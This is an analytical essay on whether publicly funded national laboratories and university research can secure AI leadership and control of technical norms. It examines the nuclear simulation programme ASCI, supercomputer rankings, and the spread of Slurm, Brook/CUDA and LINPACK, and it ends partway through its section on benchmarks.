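# Government-funded national laboratories and universities as a strategy for AI leadership and control of technical norms

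## The strategy and the institutions behind it

Governments fund scientific research partly to gain leadership, expecting that the country with the best research will be ahead in the technologies that come out of it. Supporters of this strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a state that funds national laboratories, which are large research centres, and university research will lead in AI. They expect other countries to then adopt its technical norms, meaning its ways of building, measuring and testing the technology. American supporters see a precedent in nuclear weapons research. After 1992 the United States stopped explosive tests of nuclear weapons, and its laboratories turned to computer simulation to check that the weapons would still work.

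Laid out in order, the strategy consists of four claims:

1. Public money buys machines, people and methods.
2. These machines, people and methods produce a technical lead.
3. Other countries adopt the leader's technical norms.
4. The state that paid keeps some control over those norms.

Control of a technical norm could mean the power to change it later, or to withhold the tools it depends on. It could also mean something weaker, such as understanding the norm earlier and better than anyone else.

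Each of the four links can fail even if the other three hold. Money buys less new science than it seems to if the buildings are falling apart, and *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) cites a 2024 White House finding that nearly 40% of the US Department of Energy's facilities are substandard or inadequate for their purpose. Good equipment and researchers don't put a country ahead if a rival has more of both. Even if a country leads, others may prefer cheaper alternatives or their own. A method can also spread around the world while its sponsor loses all control over it, because anyone may use published research.

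### Leadership and norms

People in this debate use "leadership" to mean at least three things. The first is having the best models, called frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. The second is having the best science, meaning either the deepest understanding of how AI works or the most advanced research done with it. The third is having the widest use, so that most of the world runs on the leader's products.

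Supporters of public research don't all mean the same thing by AI leadership. In *What and Why*, an article in the magazine of Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, Dickman (2025) wrote that private companies lead the world in AI development, which concedes that they have the best models. When the directors of the national laboratories warn that the United States is slipping, they count scientific papers. Budget officials in Washington talk about getting other countries to adopt American AI. A country could easily have one kind of leadership without the others. It could fund the world's best AI science without producing a frontier model, and even if one of its companies had the best model, most of the world might use a cheaper one.

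Technical norms also come in three kinds. A de facto standard spreads through use, without a formal decision. For example, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for AI models, in 2017, and competitors built on it. A formal standard is a text that a recognised standards body has written and adopted. Testing practice covers which tests people usually run to decide whether a system is good or safe enough, how they score them, and what result they accept.

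Research money probably has the most direct effect on de facto standards and testing practice, since researchers write the tools and the tests. To get a formal standard adopted, a country has to persuade a committee, and a technical lead helps only if the other members care about it. The transformer is also a reason for caution about the strategy, because a company developed it and that company's rivals profited from it.

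### Who pays for what

Four US agencies matter most to this strategy. The Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories. Its Office of Science oversees ten of them and is the largest federal funder of basic research in the physical sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). The office had $8.24 billion for 2024, of which about $1 billion went to computing, networks and applied mathematics. Much of what DOE buys is equipment too big for a university campus, such as particle accelerators, X-ray sources, research reactors and supercomputers, which outside scientists can apply to use. Since November 2025, DOE has run the Genesis Mission, a programme to join the laboratories' computers, data and instruments into one AI platform for science.

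The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE. It maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, works against the spread of nuclear weapons, and supplies the Navy with reactors and fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. Its three laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By Gallo's figures, DOE's 16 contractor-run laboratories spent about $21.3 billion of federal research money in 2024. These three, which the government built around nuclear weapons, spent $10.7 billion of that, or about half.

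The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research outside medicine, mostly at universities. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for 2026. In 2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information science, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) imply that NSF planned to spend about $636 million on AI in 2024, or 7% of its budget.

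The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the agency whose work bears most directly on technical norms. It keeps the national standards of measurement. Szakal (2026), in *NIST Strategy Overview*, counts nearly 600 calibration services and more than 1,100 reference materials, which are samples with certified properties that laboratories and firms use to check their instruments. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models from American and foreign developers. The House Science Committee reports $56 million for NIST's main AI programme in 2026, the smallest of these budgets. Officials requesting more money for CAISI in 2027 gave the "global adoption of American AI" as one purpose, an unusually direct statement of the strategy's adoption claim for a budget document.

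The government gets different things from a laboratory contract and a university grant. The laboratory model dates from the Second World War, when the government wanted scientists it could not easily hire under civil service rules. The state owns or pays for the site, and a contractor runs it and employs the staff, so many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply. The contractor may be a university (Stanford runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory), a non-profit organisation or a company set up for the purpose. DOE itself operates only one of its 17 laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Contracts last up to five years at a time, but the agency can renew them repeatedly; Gallo notes that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. A laboratory that accepts strict rules on conflicts of interest may get access to secret government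 data and companies' confidential data.

Under a grant, researchers propose a project, reviewers compare it with rival proposals, and the agency funds the winning projects for a limited time. NSF has been funding about 18% of the proposals it receives. The university employs the people, owns the buildings and decides how to do the work.

The state can therefore assign a laboratory to AI and keep it there for decades, which it can't do with a few thousand grant holders. The laboratories' freedom has limits, though. Three Washington think tanks complained in 2013 that hundreds of DOE site staff were approving and double-checking decisions that laboratory managers should make. A legal limit matters more for AI. Federal rules reserve this kind of laboratory for work that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can do as effectively, and they forbid it to use its privileged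 access to compete with firms for federal research contracts. A laboratory that proposed to build a general-purpose model like those of the leading companies would have to justify the project under these rules.

### The case in its supporters' words

The general argument goes back to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed US research during the Second World War. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) told the president that basic research is "the pacemaker of technological progress", because new products depend on new principles, which come from research done without a practical end in view. He argued that industry won't pay for enough of this research because it is "essentially noncommercial in nature", and that a nation that relies on others for such knowledge "will be slow in its industrial progress and weak in its competitive position". In 1930 industry and government, whose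 research was nearly all applied, together spent six times as much on research as universities and research institutes did. By 1940 they spent almost ten times as much. Bush proposed that Washington make up the shortfall in basic research, starting at about $10 million a year and rising to perhaps $50 million.

Bush's argument is weakest where he warns against relying on other countries for basic science. He acknowledged that nineteenth-century America had benefited greatly from European discoveries. He thought it could no longer do so, partly because industry would depend more than ever on basic science and partly because the war had ravaged Europe, a reason that stopped applying long ago.

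Today's supporters of the national laboratories like to cite Bush, but his plan only partly supports their case. He wanted the money to go to universities and research institutes, and he wanted the new agency to run no laboratories of its own. When Congress created NSF in 1950, it kept his aims of supporting basic research and training scientists. The big laboratories grew out of the atomic bomb project. Bush did, however, say the government should support research that needs "expensive capital facilities beyond the capacity of private institutions", which today could reasonably include a supercomputer. His plan offers less support for controlling technology, because he urged the government to promote the international flow of scientific information, which is hard to reconcile with keeping control of it.

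Eighty years later, the head of Los Alamos's National Security AI Office made the same argument about AI in *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025). By his account, physics after the war needed giant machines that no university could afford, while Los Alamos could not do the science without the universities. The Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's forerunner, therefore agreed to pay for facilities such as the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Pruet calls this arrangement a "pact", and he thinks AI calls for another, since "no university has the exascale-class machines needed to run the latest AI models". An exascale machine performs 10^18 calculations a second. A typical university, he says, might have 50 or 100 GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, whereas the Los Alamos machine Venado has 2,500 and some universities already work on it.

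The remark about running models is too strong if taken literally, since a university can rent access to a leading model or run an open one on a modest number of chips. But universities can't train a frontier model from scratch, or do many of the experiments that would show how such models work. Pruet's argument still holds, because he wants the machines for studying AI "for the public good". He mentions a colleague, Juston Moore, who sees a great strategic advantage for the first nation that learns to understand AI models scientifically. A state might achieve that kind of scientific leadership without owning the best model.

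Pruet himself raises a bigger problem with the comparison to accelerators. Companies are building the giant machines in AI, whereas none was building giant accelerators for physics in the 1950s. He says these companies are "so far ahead" that working with them is "the only possible path", but he doesn't want to leave AI to them because he thinks that could lead to "a very different country".

Pruet is also less nationalist than the strategy might suggest. He thinks it increasingly likely that AI will give some nations a strategic and perhaps decisive advantage, but he is "increasingly uncomfortable" with the picture of a traditional arms race. He thinks AI carries enormous risks, as China's leaders reportedly do too, and that managing them may require new kinds of international agreement. He expects every country that can afford its own AI to build it, as Britain, France, China and the United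 Arab Emirates have set out to do. If he's right, the richest countries will also be the least willing to adopt another country's norms.

Pruet describes a colleague at Los Alamos who reviews papers from rural Chinese universities. For years these were painful to read, but once the new AI tools came out, they were suddenly well written. Americans had benefited for decades from English being the language of science, and AI, in Pruet's words, "eroded that overnight". This is one reviewer's experience, and a language is not a technical norm, but the anecdote bears on control because it illustrates how a norm can survive while its home country loses the advantage.

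The fullest institutional statement of the strategy is the National Laboratory Directors Council's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in a Competitive Future* (2024). The heads of the 17 laboratories, which employ nearly 80,000 people, write that giving up the lead in new technologies, including AI, "would inevitably lead to a decline in U.S. global power". Their evidence is mostly about science. In 2003 the United States produced 20 times as many high-impact papers as China; by 2022 China had drawn level, and it has since moved ahead. On AI, they point to the laboratories' supercomputers, large scientific and secret data sets, and long-standing ties with industry. They come closest to discussing norms when they write that the laboratories "develop the standards and practices" that a country needs to profit from new technology, but they say little about how foreigners would come to adopt those standards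 and practices.

The directors also quote an International Monetary Fund estimate that supports their case less well than they seem to think. A 10% increase in a country's own basic research raises its productivity by about 0.3% on average, while a 10% increase in foreign basic research raises it by 0.6%. Much of the research one state funds therefore ends up helping others. The figures don't show that foreign research is twice as good value, because for most countries 10% of the rest of the world's research is a far larger amount than 10% of their own. But they support the hope that American methods will spread, and weaken the expectation that the American government will keep control of them.

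Critics of the strategy object that companies now outspend the government on AI and set many of the norms for it, and that a technical lead does not bring votes in a standards body. Others accept the reasoning but say that the US government is undermining the strategy by cutting research funding. Another objection is that the precedent, simulating a weapon for a single government customer and mostly in secret, may be a poor guide to a technology that companies sell worldwide.

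## What the nuclear case proves about AI

The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) was the US programme that replaced nuclear tests with computer simulation. DOE began it in 1995 and paid companies such as Intel and IBM to build much faster computers for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. ASCI got these laboratories the machines they wanted. It is a good precedent for AI only if it also put the United States ahead in supercomputing and if the conditions that let ASCI succeed also exist in AI. The evidence that it put the country ahead is mixed, and most of those conditions do not exist in AI.

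### Whether the programme caused the American lead

The timing supports the case for ASCI. At the start of 1995, before ASCI had its own budget, the fastest computer in the world was a Fujitsu at Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory. By November 1999, Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos had the three fastest. *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009) reports a 90-fold gain in computing power over four years, but the combined speed it lists for each laboratory's best machine rose only about 26-fold. ASCI's planners used a baseline in which chip performance doubled every 18 months, which would have given a gain of about sixfold. Larzelere helped to lead ASCI at its start and wrote this history under contract to Livermore, so the speeds deserve more trust than the conclusions.

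In 1995 DOE announced ASCI Red, which was to be the first computer to reach 1 teraFLOP/s, or 10^12 calculations a second. A sceptical university computer scientist predicted in an email that the industry would reach that speed on its own by 1999, with a different design. Intel's engineers did it in December 1996, so by that forecast ASCI brought the milestone forward by roughly two or three years. Betz's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* quotes a similar judgement from Horst Simon, then deputy director of another DOE laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley. Simon thought the change from custom-made supercomputer chips to ordinary computer parts would have come anyway, but not "as rapidly as it did without ASCI's investment".

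Those ordinary parts are the main reason to doubt that ASCI created the lead. ASCI Red ran on 9,216 Pentium Pros, the most powerful Intel chips then found in desktop computers. In 1994 Donald Becker and Thomas Sterling of NASA had already begun linking PCs into a single machine. Their first one joined 16 processors over an ordinary office network and ran Linux, a free operating system. By 2005 Linux clusters made up 72% of the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. ASCI's laboratories helped make such clusters much bigger, but the millions of people buying PCs made the processors cheap. This counts less against public research money in general, because NASA is a government agency and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had paid for work on massively parallel computers, which split a job among many processors, before ASCI.

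ASCI's leaders also believed they were keeping the supercomputer industry alive. Vic Reis, the DOE official behind the switch to simulation, warned in 1994 that without action the nation would be "out of the supercomputing business". Within a year of a workshop where Reis spoke, four of the nine companies that attended had gone bankrupt or left the field. ASCI then ordered machines based on technology that IBM and Silicon Graphics could also sell to commercial customers. But Intel stopped building supercomputers within about a year of finishing ASCI Red, because it was competing with the firms that bought its chips.

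Some in the trade press think the laboratories harmed their suppliers. According to The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*, American supercomputing centres have for decades paid perhaps half the list price or less. It argues that their insistence on fixed-price contracts led Silicon Graphics and Cray to sell to a larger company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), and that IBM left because it could not afford the losses.

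Cray is also the best evidence for the other side. Sandia ordered ASCI Red's successor from Cray in 2004, and HPE Cray machines hold six of the top ten places in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). Supporters can reasonably argue that such orders kept a builder of very large machines in business through lean years. It is harder to argue that ASCI gave the country its chip industry, which already had far more customers than just the laboratories.

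### What the auditors found

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), examined DOE's supercomputers twice in ASCI's early years. The first audit, *Information Technology* (1998), covered seven national laboratories that had spent over $800 million on buying and running supercomputers in four years. In 1997 the laboratories used about 59% of their available processor time, with individual laboratories ranging from 31% to 75%. DOE had justified its largest machines by the need to run very large programs, yet fewer than 5% of the jobs on them used more than half of the processors. Nobody at DOE could say at a given moment how many supercomputers it had, what they cost or how heavily they were used.

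DOE disagreed with most of this. It objected that counting jobs was misleading, because the few large jobs on ASCI Red accounted for over 80% of its use. GAO accepted the figure but noted that ASCI Red was busy only 43% of the time, so the large jobs took up about a third of the time available. DOE also argued that such machines reach their practical limit well below 100% use, and that secrecy made the ASCI machines very hard to share. GAO answered that some laboratories reached 70% to 75% use, and that Sandia had specified a machine that could switch between secret and open work in under 30 minutes.

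DOE has a point about the large jobs, since a machine bought for a few calculations that no other machine can do may be worth having even if it often stands idle. But that doesn't explain why the department stopped collecting usage figures in 1995. The best-used machines were at Lawrence Berkeley, which served DOE-funded researchers across the country, so a state that buys AI computers for its laboratories would probably get more out of them by letting universities use them too.

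The second audit, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1999), examined ASCI itself. DOE's cost estimate for 1996 to 2001 had risen from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. GAO attributed the increase partly to the shift from test-based experiments to simulation and partly to poor estimating. The programme had hundreds of milestones, but its managers had not defined criteria for meeting most of them and kept no systematic record of progress. The hardware suppliers had done better, meeting most of their contract milestones, although some machines had not passed all their acceptance tests.

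DOE agreed to define its milestones and report on them every quarter. It refused to track costs by project, arguing that research needs some budget flexibility, and it refused to supervise ASCI as closely as its most important projects. GAO still lists all three of its recommendations as implemented, although the accompanying notes record that DOE rejected two of them.

GAO was judging ASCI in its fourth year, and Larzelere reports that the programme had met all its major goals by 2005, so the criticism does not show that it failed. The audits matter to the AI argument because, without costs for each project, nobody can say how much of the lead in computing a given sum bought, or whether half the money would have bought most of it.

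### How long the lead lasted

American machines held first place on the TOP500 until 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator, a computer for climate research, took it. The Earth Simulator used custom-made vector processors, which ASCI had given up in favour of ordinary chips. IBM's BlueGene/L, made for Livermore, regained first place for the United States in 2004.

China took the lead in supercomputing in 2010. The US government tried to slow it by banning sales of American chips to Chinese supercomputer projects, but China spent billions on its own technology. According to Betz, a single Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, at one point nearly outperformed all the computers at the US weapons laboratories combined. Summit, at DOE's Oak Ridge laboratory, restored the American lead in 2018, but Japan retook it two years later.

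The United States then led again, and in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) the three fastest machines all belong to DOE laboratories. Seven months later LineShine, a Shenzhen computer new to the list, took first place at 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 21% faster than Livermore's El Capitan. It was still first in the November ranking (TOP500, 2026). 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, notes that US export controls kept the Shenzhen centre from using American graphics processors. Twice now the United States has withheld its chips from Chinese supercomputers, and both times China has reached first place with its own, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control a technology by controlling the tools.

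First place on this list is weak evidence of strength in AI, however. The list ranks computers only by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations at high precision. AI mostly uses less precise arithmetic, and LineShine came only fourth on a benchmark that allows it. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might show China's wish for self-sufficiency more than its standing in AI. The United States also has far more machines on the list, 163 against China's 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). This gap is hard to interpret because, as TechSpot points out, Chinese institutions have largely stayed off the list since 2023.

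American suppliers have kept their lead much better than American laboratories have. Eight of the top ten supercomputers run on processors from AMD, Intel or Nvidia, including machines in Germany, Italy and Switzerland. If the nuclear programme left a durable advantage, it is probably in these companies. But they sell mostly to other customers, so it's hard to say how much of their position they owe to the programme.

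France provides a rough check on this argument. It conducted its last nuclear test in 1996, started its own simulation programme and worked with Bull, a French computer maker. Bull can now build one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its JUPITER machine, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, ranks fifth in the world and was the first in Europe to reach an exaFLOP/s. But JUPITER's processors and internal network come from Nvidia, and no machine in France is in the top ten.

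France has roughly a tenth of America's economic output, so it could not be expected to lead the world and is better compared with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland together have five of the top ten supercomputers, two of which belong to Eni, an Italian energy company. Only one of the ten, El Capitan, belongs to a weapons laboratory. A country can evidently reach the top ten without a programme like ASCI, and France's programme may have helped Bull survive without giving France a lead.

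### Simulation and the test ban

ASCI affected one international norm, the political norm against nuclear testing. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories tell the president whether the weapons are still safe and reliable. A director with serious doubts and no other way to settle them would have to ask for a test explosion. Simulation, checked against laboratory experiments and data from over 1,000 past tests, gave the directors another way to settle such doubts. GAO called the programme a major factor in US support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions.

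Congress imposed a moratorium on American nuclear tests in 1992, three years before ASCI began, so simulation did not start it. According to Betz, the laboratories and the military wanted to resume testing, while others wanted to stop for good. Reis proposed a compromise in which funding would stay at about $4 billion to $5 billion a year but go to computers and experiments. Many weapon designers hated the idea. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, recalled that they were "extremely skeptical" and that he overruled them. The compromise held at home, although the Senate voted down the test ban treaty in 1999. It persuaded fewer people abroad, and India and Pakistan both carried out nuclear tests in 1998.

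Critics object that simulation preserved the skill of designing nuclear weapons, which a test ban should let fade. India made a version of this objection in 1996 when it refused to sign a treaty that left laboratories free to improve weapons without exploding them. Official documents partly support the critics. In a 1994 policy review, the Pentagon told DOE to maintain the ability to design, build and certify new weapons, and GAO expected ASCI to help certify replacement parts and entire weapons. The Next Platform says approvingly that simulation "saved the art of weapons design and the budgets for it".

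Defenders can reply that a weapon design is of limited use to a state that can't test it. GAO itself expected the treaty to keep old weapons in service longer, because the laboratories could not certify new designs without tests. Defenders can also say that the laboratories and the military would have fought the moratorium much harder without the promise to preserve these skills.

The second reply seems stronger, because the first weakens as simulation improves. In *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), the National Academies, which advise the government on science, gave the rapid development of new ways to deliver nuclear weapons as one reason to buy faster computers. A program good enough to show that an old bomb still works would probably also help design a new one.

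Replacing tests with simulation also suited the leader better than it suited latecomers. The United States could give up testing with relatively little loss because it had already tested so much. A country that has run few or no tests has little data to check a simulation against. The Next Platform points out that India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons without being supercomputing powers, so they could easily regard simulation as a luxury. A similar problem could arise in AI if the leading country proposed testing methods that only its own laboratories had the data and machines to use.

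### Whether AI offers the same conditions

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. State laboratories as a route to technical leadership are not among the four areas, so the argument from ASCI seems to have received less scrutiny than, for example, proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

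Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who say the two technologies are too different. Even without a close resemblance, the analogy can supply concepts, help people avoid past mistakes and make bold proposals respectable. But Hatz acknowledges that copying a policy does require a close resemblance. People who cite ASCI as a model have copying in mind, so they need to show that AI resembles nuclear simulation in the ways that mattered. ASCI worked largely because it had a single mission, a measurable target, the state as a main customer, and secrecy.

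ASCI existed to find out whether particular weapons would still work. When Sandia proposed one computer design and Los Alamos and Livermore proposed another, officials paid for both because they could justify the cost by a single purpose that few in Washington disputed. AI has no such purpose. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology whose most common uses are likely to be commercial or in military tasks other than weapons. A government can still choose a narrower job that is much closer to ASCI's, such as designing materials or testing models for dangerous abilities, but success at that job would not amount to leadership in AI.

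ASCI's managers had a measurable hardware goal of 100 teraFLOP/s by 2004. They also had a deadline, because they expected the last designers with nuclear test experience to begin retiring around 2005. Even so, GAO found most of the software milestones too vague to assess. Establishing that a simulation is right is much harder than measuring a computer's speed, even with results from real explosions to compare against, as ASCI had.

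In AI, a government can count chips or FLOP/s as easily as ASCI did, but it has no agreed measure of leadership or safety. It also has no archive of past tests that would establish how a new kind of model will behave in general use. Even NNSA, the agency with the most experience of checking simulations, still had to work out when it could trust AI. In 2023 the National Academies recommended that NNSA develop machine-learning methods reliable enough for its own work, and expected AI to complement physics simulation without replacing it.

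Larzelere writes that until the mid-1990s, supercomputer companies designed their machines for their best-paying customer, the government. That market was already shrinking when ASCI began, so it chose designs that companies could also sell elsewhere. The laboratories could still get Intel, IBM and Silicon Graphics to develop new machines.

By 2023 they had lost much of this influence. The National Academies found that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had far more influence than NNSA over technology and talent. Many of the most advanced chip designs were no longer for sale because the cloud companies made them for their own use. One company was assembling every American exascale machine. The committee concluded that "business-as-usual will not be adequate". It warned that NNSA might in future find no supplier willing to take the financial risk of building what it needs, and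 urged the agency to offer suppliers closer partnerships and better returns.

The shift has continued. Only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 TOP500, the fewest ever, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres' demand for new hardware. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

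Part of NNSA's problem is that chips made for AI have lower precision and limited fast memory, which may not suit its physics programs. A laboratory doing AI research wants much the same chips as companies do, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to design special ones. But it has to bid for them against far richer buyers, and it has little say in how the next chips are designed.

The weapons programs and much of the data were secret. This did little harm to ASCI's main mission, since the government was the only customer for the results, but it hindered ASCI when it tried to influence other scientists. Dona Crawford, who ran computing at Livermore, said in 2005 that if only weapons scientists had used the big machines, the rest of the laboratory would never have accepted simulation as an equal of theory and experiment. The laboratories therefore looked for cheaper machines that their other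 scientists could use, and ASCI planned to set aside 10% of its computers' capacity for outsiders such as universities.

Secrets would also be harder to keep in AI. In a study described by Hatz, Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and he expects key AI ideas to leak at a similar rate even under protection as strict as that at Los Alamos. AI Frontiers adds that a trained model is software, which people can copy indefinitely, whereas a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Strict security also makes hiring harder. The National Academies found that it limited the recruitment of foreign scientists when companies were already offering higher pay and more resources.

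Secrecy makes it harder still to get other countries to adopt a norm. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to see AI proposals the same way if the proposals lock in one country's technical advantage. A government that wants other countries to adopt its AI testing methods would have to publish enough for them to check the methods themselves, and so give up some of the control that the strategy promises.

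## How publicly funded research becomes a technical norm

How much influence a government keeps over a method it funded depends partly on how the method spreads. American public money has helped create technical norms through shared software, a programming model, benchmarks, an engineering method and a public competition. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is now in charge in two of these cases.

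### Shared software: Slurm

A supercomputer has many users, and a program called a scheduler decides whose work runs next and on which processors. A user might ask for 64 GPUs for 12 hours. The scheduler puts the request in a queue, starts the job once enough GPUs are free, and stops it if it runs past 12 hours. *Job scheduling on high-performance computing systems* (Poldrack, 2026) identifies Slurm as the most common scheduler today.

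In 2001 Lawrence Livermore was looking into replacing proprietary supercomputers with clusters of ordinary hardware running open-source software, which anyone may read, change and share. According to SchedMD, the company that now maintains Slurm, the laboratory found no suitable open-source program for managing such clusters, so its developers wrote Slurm and released it in 2002. The two lead developers, Morris Jette and Danny Auble, founded SchedMD in 2010. Slurm stayed free, and the company earned its money from support and maintenance.

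Foreign governments were early customers and partners. SchedMD's company history (2019) says its first support contract was with the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Slurm's users held their first meeting in Paris at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, which runs France's nuclear weapons simulations. Ten years after Livermore started the project, about 30% of the TOP500 machines used Slurm, according to R&D World. SchedMD has since put the share at over 65%.

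China's National University of Defense Technology also used a version of Slurm on Tianhe-2, a supercomputer it built that led the TOP500 from 2013 to 2015. In 2015 the US government stopped American chips from reaching the university, but it had no comparable way to take back software that a US weapons laboratory had already given away.

AI companies adopted Slurm later. Training a large model means running one job on thousands of chips, which is the kind of work Slurm was designed for. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use it for some tasks, including parts of AI training. OpenAI uses a different method based on Google's technology, so the norm is common but not universal. Habit seems to explain much of Slurm's wide use. Microsoft's (2026) guide to running Slurm on Kubernetes, the system many cloud engineers prefer, begins with the observation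 that "Researchers know Slurm".

In December 2025 Nvidia bought SchedMD, which had 40 employees, and promised to keep developing Slurm as "open-source, vendor-neutral software". Some engineers and executives told Cherney and Nellis they were afraid Nvidia would write updates for its own chips before those of rivals such as AMD. They said the cluster software made by Bright Computing, which Nvidia bought in 2022, now runs worse on other companies' chips unless users do extra work. Nvidia denies this.

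The US government also depends on Slurm. In a 2024 tender for a new supercomputer, Los Alamos wrote that it expected Slurm to be the main scheduler and would buy support directly from SchedMD. After Nvidia bought SchedMD, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Energy and Defense secretaries, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), whether any binding contract requires Nvidia to keep Slurm open and neutral.

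Warren overstated the case by writing that the purchase had made Slurm one of Nvidia's "proprietary offerings", since the code is still open. In October 2026, Nvidia also released the full code of Run:ai, another scheduler it had bought (Nvidia, 2026), which makes the company less likely to close Slurm. But this does little to settle the engineers' worry, because Nvidia could keep all of Slurm open and still be slow to support AMD's chips. Anyone may copy the code and develop it independently, but they would need to find people who understand it as well as SchedMD's staff, who now work for Nvidia.

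### A programming model: Brook and CUDA

GPUs were originally chips for drawing images, which means doing the same small calculation for many pixels at once. Scientists saw that they could use this power for other work, but in the early 2000s they had to express their problems as drawing tasks. Ian Buck and others at Stanford removed most of this difficulty with Brook, an extension of the programming language C. In Brook, the programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, and applies it to every item in a long list of data, called a stream. Because the items don't depend on one another, the chip can work on many at once.

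*Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) reports tests of the Brook system on five tasks, including image segmentation and ray tracing, which calculates how light falls in a scene. The Brook programs ran about as fast as GPU code specialists had written by hand, and up to seven times faster than versions for an ordinary processor.

Some of the money behind Brook came from the nuclear simulation programme. Brook was the programming language of Merrimac, a Stanford design for a new kind of supercomputer. *Merrimac* (2003), a paper by Dally, Hanrahan, Buck and colleagues, acknowledges support from NNSA "under the ASCI Alliances program", two DARPA projects and NSF fellowships. ASCI used the alliances to bring in universities. According to Larzelere, Stanford's part was to simulate a turbine engine, which is hard in some of the same ways as simulating a weapon but isn't secret. Stanford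 University's *Merrimac Group* (2004), a page on the site of the centre that did the turbine simulation, records that the group was writing its first applications in Brook.

The link to ASCI is firm for Merrimac and the Brook language. It is weaker for the version of Brook that ran on graphics chips, which used a subset of the language and may have had other sponsors too. Nobody seems to have worked out what share of the total funding came from the weapons budget.

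Merrimac itself never became a product. The team wanted to join 8,192 custom chips into a machine that ran at about 1 petaFLOP/s (10^15 calculations a second), but they had tested the chip only in simulation. They mentioned in passing that graphics chips, such as one from Nvidia, already came close to the price and performance they were hoping for. As with the PC processors in ASCI Red, the cheap part that millions of consumers were already buying did better than the purpose-built one.

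Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and led the work on CUDA, which the company released in 2007. William Dally, the head of the Merrimac project, became Nvidia's chief scientist in 2009. CUDA still runs one kernel across many pieces of data, but it gives the programmer more control over the chip's memory. It officially supports only Nvidia's chips, and most AI software came to rely on it.

In *The Origins of GPU Computing*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, Dally and Hanrahan conclude that government-funded academic research "directly led to the development of GPU computing". They know the history better than almost anyone, but they are also describing the importance of their own work. At the time, a group at the University of Waterloo in Canada was building a system similar to theirs, called Sh, and GPU makers had a commercial reason to find new uses for their chips. Public money trained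 the people who made GPU computing work at Nvidia and probably brought the technology forward by some years, but someone would likely have developed it anyway.

Nvidia's rivals had access to the same research. Stanford released Brook, a publicly funded language, under open-source licences, and the version on SourceForge also ran on AMD's hardware. AMD offered developers its own edition, Brook+. CUDA, a closed descendant of Brook owned by Nvidia, still won, largely because Nvidia supported it on its ordinary gaming cards and spent years writing libraries and teaching people to use it.

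### Benchmarks: LINPACK and ImageNet

LINPACK, the test used to rank computers in the TOP500, began in the 1970s as a set of programs for solving linear equations. NSF supported the project, and much of the work took place at Argonne National Laboratory. The 1979 user's guide included a table of how long various computers took to solve a sample problem, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. People soon began using the timings to compare computers.

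Solving n equations with n unknowns takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. Solving 10 million equations takes about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, which a machine running at 1 exaFLOP/s would finish in around 11 minutes.

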